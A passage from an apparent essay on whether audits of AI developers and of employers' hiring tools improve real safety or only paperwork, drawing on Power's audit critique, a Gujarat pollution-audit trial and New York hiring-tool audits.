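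The Gujarat trial of environmental audits also provides evidence that audits can change behaviour. Factories that could not choose or pay their own auditors reduced their pollution, which is hard to reconcile with the view that audits are only a ritual. But the result may not carry over to AI, because pollution can be physically measured and the measurements repeated, while most claims about an AI developer's safety cannot be checked this way. The trial supports a narrower reply to Power, that the design of an audit determines whether it improves anything besides the paperwork.

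Another reply to Power's criticism is that good records are useful in themselves. METR could compare Anthropic's public statement with the company's private estimate only because Anthropic had kept that estimate. The developer with the standard form may also find it easier to reconstruct its decisions after an accident than it would have from last year's untidy reviews. Power's criticism is strongest when records replace the work they are supposed to describe.

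Power feared that organisations would become too good at satisfying auditors, but most of the New York employers that Wright and colleagues examined published no audit. A law that gave employers less discretion might produce many more audits. The city would need those audits to find out whether employers had made their tools fairer or had just learned to pass the audits.

Researchers could test Power's argument by comparing companies' audit results with their later incidents. If companies with clean audit reports have as many serious incidents as companies with bad ones, the audit reports probably measure little except how well a company prepares for an audit. The researchers would have to count incidents carefully, because a company with good monitoring notices and reports more of them, and so could look more dangerous than a company that never checks.
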